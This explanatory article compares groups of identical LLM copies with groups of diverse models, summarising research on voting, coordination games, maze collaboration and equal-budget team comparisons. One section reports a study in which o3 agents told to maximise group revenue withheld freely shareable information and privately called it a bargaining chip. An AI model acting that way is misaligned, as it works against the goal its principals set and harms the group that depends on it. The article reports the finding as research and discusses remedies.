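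In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". Under its conditions, a random group from a large enough pool of problem solvers outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, and that whenever one solver is stuck, another type of solver in the pool can improve on its answer.

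The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the assumptions almost contain the conclusion. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the same solver, so they all get stuck at the same point. A large enough random group contains every type of solver, and by assumption some solver can always improve the answer. The comparison with clones is still realistic for swarms, because designers do run many copies of their best model. But the assumption that some solver can always improve the answer fails on the 17 mathematics problems that all of Chen's models missed.

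### Which differences help most?

Researchers have measured the sources of diversity in different ways, so this ranking is tentative.

| Source | Measured effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About 6 points | The average of one-model groups |
| Tools | Up to 3.55% | The best other method at similar cost |
| Persona | 0.5 points with one model, 5.3 with several | The same kind of group without personas |
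| Sampling temperature | No change, with 2.2 effective judges in both cases | The same nine judges at temperature 0 |

The model and persona figures compare the best accuracies in Yang and colleagues' voting experiments. Model diversity ranks first, but the comparison with an average overstates its benefit. Chen's 2.7 points may be a fairer estimate of what it adds when the models are equally good. Model diversity can also make a group's ideas more varied. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups with personas from different disciplines produced the least varied ideas when all agents ran on one model. With mixed models they produced the most varied ideas, but the experiment covered only five topics and the difference from other groups could have been chance.

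The figure for tools comes from *TUMIX* (2025), in which agents on Gemini 2.5 models used different combinations of written reasoning, code and web search. Tools can give one copy information that the others don't have, which is a good reason to expect the copies to make different errors. But the agents also read and refined each other's answers, so different tools may not explain the whole gain.

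Personas come third because their effect depends heavily on the task and the other agents. They can also make individual agents less accurate, as Hu and colleagues found on a knowledge test. Raising the temperature comes last. In Kohli's panel, setting it to 0.5 did not change how correlated the judges' errors were. Repeated sampling can still improve on one answer, as Self-MoA shows, but the samples all come from the same model, so they share the mistakes it makes most often.

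### When diversity wins

Diversity wins when the extra agents are nearly as good as the best one, make different mistakes, and belong to a group that can make use of a correct answer when one of them finds it. (Different models may also work together less smoothly, which none of these calculations include.)

For averaged estimates, the variance formula shows how much worse the extra agents can be. Let σ_c² and r_c be the error variance and correlation of copies, and σ_m² and r_m those of a mixed group. If neither group has a shared bias, the mixed group is more accurate when

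σ_m² [1 + (n − 1)r_m] < σ_c² [1 + (n − 1)r_c]

Chen's correlations are 0.80 for samples of one model and 0.42 for different models. They come from right-or-wrong answers, so using them to compare error variances is only an illustration. With three agents, the mixed group does better if its agents' error variance is less than 1.41 times that of the copies, which allows typical errors about 19% larger. With very many agents, the limit rises to about 1.9 times, so a mixed group whose agents have twice the variance does worse at any size.

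When a swarm has to choose between answers, it also needs a way to identify the correct one. In the earlier example where two of three agents were wrong on most questions, the majority was right only 25% of the time. At least one agent always had the correct answer, though, so a perfect checker would have scored 100%.

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a selection bottleneck, in which the value of diversity depends on how well the team selects its final answer. In its model, a diverse team does worse than a team of identical agents when the selector is poor, and better once the selector's quality passes a threshold. The selector makes little difference for identical agents because their answers are so similar. In the paper's experiments, having a judge pick one answer worked much better than merging them all. The merged answers lost to a single-model baseline more than 80% of the time.

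Choosing a model before seeing any answers is also difficult. On Chen's easier mix of tests, choosing perfectly among 15 models would have added 4.4 points to the best model's score, but a trained selector added only about half a point. When Chen asked GPT-5 mini to choose, it picked the best overall model for every question and so added nothing.

Checking is easier in the bank-statement project. If one agent reads 03/04 as 3 April and three copies read it as 4 March, a vote gives the wrong answer. But a transaction dated 25/04 would show that the bank writes the day first, and one dissenting agent would be enough to make the others look for such a date.

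## When do identical copies work better than different agents?

Copies work better when any free agent should be able to take the next job and no job needs a special tool or a second opinion. A group of copies is also easier to test and repair. But many models do worse at a task when they share it with a copy of themselves than when they do it alone.

### Covering for each other

In the bank-statement project, A, B and C could each build, test or review. Suppose nine one-hour jobs are waiting: six building, two testing and one reviewing. The order doesn't matter. Three copies that take whatever comes next finish in three hours. A builder, a tester and a reviewer that each stick to their own work need six hours, because the builder has six jobs. The tester is idle for four of those hours and the reviewer for five.

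Specialists may work faster. If k agents each do one kind of work, and the most common kind makes up a share p of the jobs, the specialists finish sooner only if they are more than k × p times as fast as generalists. Here they must be more than 3 × 2/3 = 2 times as fast. If the jobs were split evenly among the three kinds, any gain in speed would be enough. Copies therefore suit projects whose mix of work is hard to predict.

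Copies also keep the work going when an agent crashes. Say each of the three agents has an independent 10% chance of crashing. If each is the only one that can do its kind of work, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that some kind of work stops. With three copies, work stops only if all three crash, which has a 0.1% chance (0.1³). But crashes are not always independent. If the company that serves the model has an outage, every copy stops at once, while a mixed group might carry on.

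Specialists also have to hand work over. A reviewer must read the builder's code before it can start, and the builder may have to answer questions. An agent that carries on with its own work skips this step.

Using one model doesn't guarantee any of these benefits, because rules can make one copy irreplaceable, as they did with the Minecraft team's "sole fertilizer operator".

### One test for every agent

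If a designer tries an agent on 300 typical cases and sees no serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 1%. This holds for every copy with the same prompt and tools, while six different models would need 1,800 cases to give the same assurance about each one. To test how the agents work in pairs, the designer would need to cover only one pairing for identical copies but 36 for the six models, if each model can also be paired with a copy of itself and it matters which agent goes first.

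Improving the prompt or adding a missing instruction also fixes every copy at once. But any fault the tests miss will be in every copy. Tests of fresh agents are also less informative about agents that have worked for ten hours, since their contexts will have diverged.

### Ready-made conventions

Copies may also settle on the same conventions without discussing them. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can remove the wall at a cost of 5 points, or she can use a light as a signal for free. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. (Either player can also opt out for a point or less.)

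The players earn the full 10 points if both take "light on" to mean "cat", or if both take it to mean "dog". Without an agreement, the sensible choice is to remove the wall and earn 5.

Five models each wrote six programs to play the game, in separate runs. Every program could play both parts. The table shows the average score when a program played with itself, with another program from the same model, and with programs from the other models.

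| Model | With itself | Same model, separate run | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

This explains why people can cite the study for opposite claims. Hayler and colleagues stress in their abstract that agents fail to coordinate, and on average they did. But programs written by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 worked almost perfectly with others from the same model and badly with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had no such advantage, because their conventions changed from run to run. Each model's score in the middle column comes from only three pairs, so one more matching pair could change it a lot.

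In the study's nine games of this kind, pairs from the same model scored higher on average than mixed pairs in six, the same in two and slightly lower in one, though many of the gaps were small. The lower score came in a game set in a narrow tunnel, where one agent has to let the other pass and having the same habits helps little.

Telling agents that they are copies can make them perform worse. In another version of Cat & Dog, agents chose each move directly instead of writing a program. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt said that its partner was an identical instance. It turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so the light gave Bob no information. The agents seem to have assumed that a copy would share their convention, but they had no consistent one.

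Hayler and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. This raised the average score of mixed pairs from −0.5 to 4.5, close to the safe 5 points. But it lowered the score of pairs of identical Gemini programs from 10 to 5, because it made them give up a convention that already worked.

### Do newer models still need to be copies?

The advantage of shared conventions is shrinking for the strongest models. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write, test and revise a program, and told them to make it work with unknown partners. It used harder games, including Overcooked V2, where two players prepare meals together, and Yokai, a cooperative memory card game.

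In one version of Yokai, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.1 with themselves and 6.9 with programs from other Fable runs, while a small sample of human pairs scored 5.7. Programs from different model families also worked well together, and the best such pair combined Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. Both the newer models and the chance to revise seem to matter. Weaker models still did worse, and on one Overcooked layout even Claude Opus 5 scored 209 points with its own program but only 120 with programs from other Opus runs.

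The instructions also affected how well programs worked together. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise a program's score in games with a copy of itself, the more capable models found more specialised strategies that worked less well with programs from other runs. Designers who want interchangeable copies should test them with partners from separate runs.

Predicting a copy may also get harder in a larger group, because an agent has to predict how several others will divide among the options instead of predicting one partner's choice. Sinishaw and colleagues tested eleven small open-weight models in games between two teams of two or three copies each. A few models beat the Nash equilibrium in most types of game with two possible actions, but nearly all scores were below it with three actions.

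Mixing models doesn't always cause a breakdown, either. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams in Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams made up entirely of Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up entirely of o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok agent and one to four o4-mini agents tended to score in between. Adding a stronger agent helped the weaker ones, but a designer who could use Grok for every player would have done better with copies.

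### Two halves of a maze

These games restrict what players can tell each other, but most swarms let agents talk. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking is enough. They gave two agents maps of the same maze, a six-by-six grid. Each map hid about half of the squares, but together the two maps showed them all. The agents could write whatever they liked to each other but had to agree on every move. The score was roughly the share of the route they completed.

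Most of the 32 models tested did significantly worse at mazes when two copies each had half of the map than when a single agent had both halves. The single-agent test was meant to separate skill at mazes from skill at collaboration. Performance often dropped most in small models trained to imitate larger ones.

Identical copies can still misunderstand each other. In one failure, two Grok 3 agents with the same weights described squares with pairs of numbers such as (1, 2). The first meant row 1, column 2, but the second read it as column 1, row 2. The start and goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same under either convention, so the agents had no early sign of the mix-up.

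Pairs of copies were less likely to disagree than mixed pairs, with 0.6 times the odds of disagreeing about anything. When copies did disagree, they argued about the same kinds of things as mixed pairs. But agreement isn't always useful, since a pair can agree on a wrong move.

The opening message had a large effect. Pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents scored 0.39. Mixed pairs scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In Davidson and colleagues' examples, o3 opened by listing its squares and explaining its coordinates. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 partly imitated it and planned only a step or two ahead.

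This is the basis of relay inference, a method in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weak one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak copies. The message could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half of the maze. Bringing o3 in later to rescue a conversation between weak agents worked less well. A swarm of weak copies might therefore gain a lot from one stronger agent that sets the conventions and then leaves.

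These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less when they collaborate. The experiment still shows that a model's solo score is a poor guide to how well its copies will work together.

### Withholding free help

Copies may also fail to help each other even when helping is easy. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran groups of ten copies for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. A public directory listed who had what. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender still had the information afterwards, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

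A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking, answering and submitting. Groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, and groups running Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. Groups running o3 reached 17%, while those running the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 groups reached 95% of the maximum, so they knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. When the software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer, the groups reached only 15%. The o3 agents wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of their private notes. One called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though nothing in the game rewarded bargaining.

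The low scores with automatic requests may overstate how often agents withhold information in normal play. Automating the requests should not hurt a group whose agents behave as before, but the scores of o3-mini groups fell from 50% to 17%. The automatic requests must have changed how these agents behaved, perhaps because there were so many requests.

Yadav and colleagues then tried two simple remedies. In one, they gave agents an explicit protocol of requesting everything they needed, sending whatever others asked for, and submitting finished tasks immediately. In the other, they gave the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece it shared.

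| Model | Tasks completed, as a share of the maximum | Change with protocol | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | +99% | +75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | +78% | +47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | +6% | −5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | +2% | +1% |

The researchers recommend protocols for agents that are bad at carrying out the work and bonuses for agents that won't share. GPT-5 mini is a partial exception. It did very well when the software answered requests, so its main problem was sharing, but the protocol helped it more than the bonus did, probably because the protocol also told agents to send what others asked for.

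All ten agents in a group had the same bad habit because they ran on the same model. That made the failure severe, but it also meant that one added instruction could improve the whole group. In a mixed group, a designer might have to find a different fix for each model.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A team usually uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently. In the other three, they discussed the work, took directions from a coordinator, or did both. The table shows how much better or worse the teams did than a single agent.

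| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning how to craft objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial research splits into parts that agents can do at the same time, such as reading company filings and searching the news. Even the independent agents scored 57% higher than a single agent, which means that much of the gain didn't need coordination. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the previous one. A single agent could make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the third agent's work was necessary.

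Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain and coordination still used part of the budget. The 45% threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

The comparison probably overrates the teams with a coordinator and underrates the groups of independent agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that single agents took 7.2 turns on average and teams with a coordinator took 27.7, so the budgets were not strictly equal. The independent agents' answers were joined together, and a vote or a test of each answer might have improved their results.

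Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared all three options more directly. They used questions that require several facts in sequence and limited the total number of reasoning tokens. The options were a single agent, a group of copies that answered separately with a judge choosing the best answer, and a team on the same model with different roles (two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic).

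With 500 tokens per question, the single agent was right 39.0% of the time on average, the team with roles 36.5% and the group of copies 31.0%. Each copy had to attempt the whole question with only part of the budget, which may explain why the copies came last. Across most models and larger budgets, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best. Teams did better with 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning.

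Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything one agent knows and M is a message it writes from that, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. If the context holds 2 bits and a summary keeps 1.5, the next agent can't recover the missing half bit from the summary. But a single agent may not be able to make full use of a context that is very long or full of irrelevant text, and a team that filters it may do better. The limit also doesn't apply to teams whose members gather new information, as they can in financial research.

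Overall, the experiments favour a single agent for connected steps that fit in one context. Copies work well for many separate pieces of work, especially if a test can identify the good results. A coordinated team can help when the pieces have to fit together, or when one agent's discoveries change what the others should do. None of these experiments compares copies with agents on different models at equal cost, so the results are better evidence about how to organise agents than about which models to mix.

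### The smallest system that does the job

Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination "will dominate over uncoordinated brute-force search". One reason to believe this is that newer models can work together better, as Sonnet 5 did in the game-building experiment. If that improvement continues, coordination will take less effort and more tasks will benefit from a team.

The opposing view is that a designer should use the smallest system that does the job. Every extra agent adds messages to read, another way to fail and another record to check when something goes wrong. Better models also make single agents stronger, which leaves less for a team to improve. Anthropic points out that for agents, "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". People specialise partly because learning a trade takes years, but an agent that can read the instructions for a job in a minute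 has less need to hand it to a specialist.

For example, suppose the builder in the bank-statement project could check its own code with 20,000 tokens, while a separate reviewer would need another 30,000 to read the project first. The reviewer would use 50,000 tokens in total, two and a half times as many as the builder. It is worth the extra money only if it catches mistakes the builder would miss, which is more likely if it has sample statements from the bank or runs on a different model.

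The two views conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compares coordinated agents with uncoordinated ones, and its 45 security agents specialised although they began as copies. Its prediction is therefore about dividing the work and doesn't require different models. A designer could start with one agent, add copies when the work splits into separate pieces, and let them specialise if that saves tokens.

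Comparisons at equal budgets usually ignore how long the work takes. Sixteen agents finished Carlini's compiler in two weeks, and one agent using the same number of tokens at the same speed would have needed most of a year. When there is a deadline, the smallest system that can finish in time may be a large group of copies.
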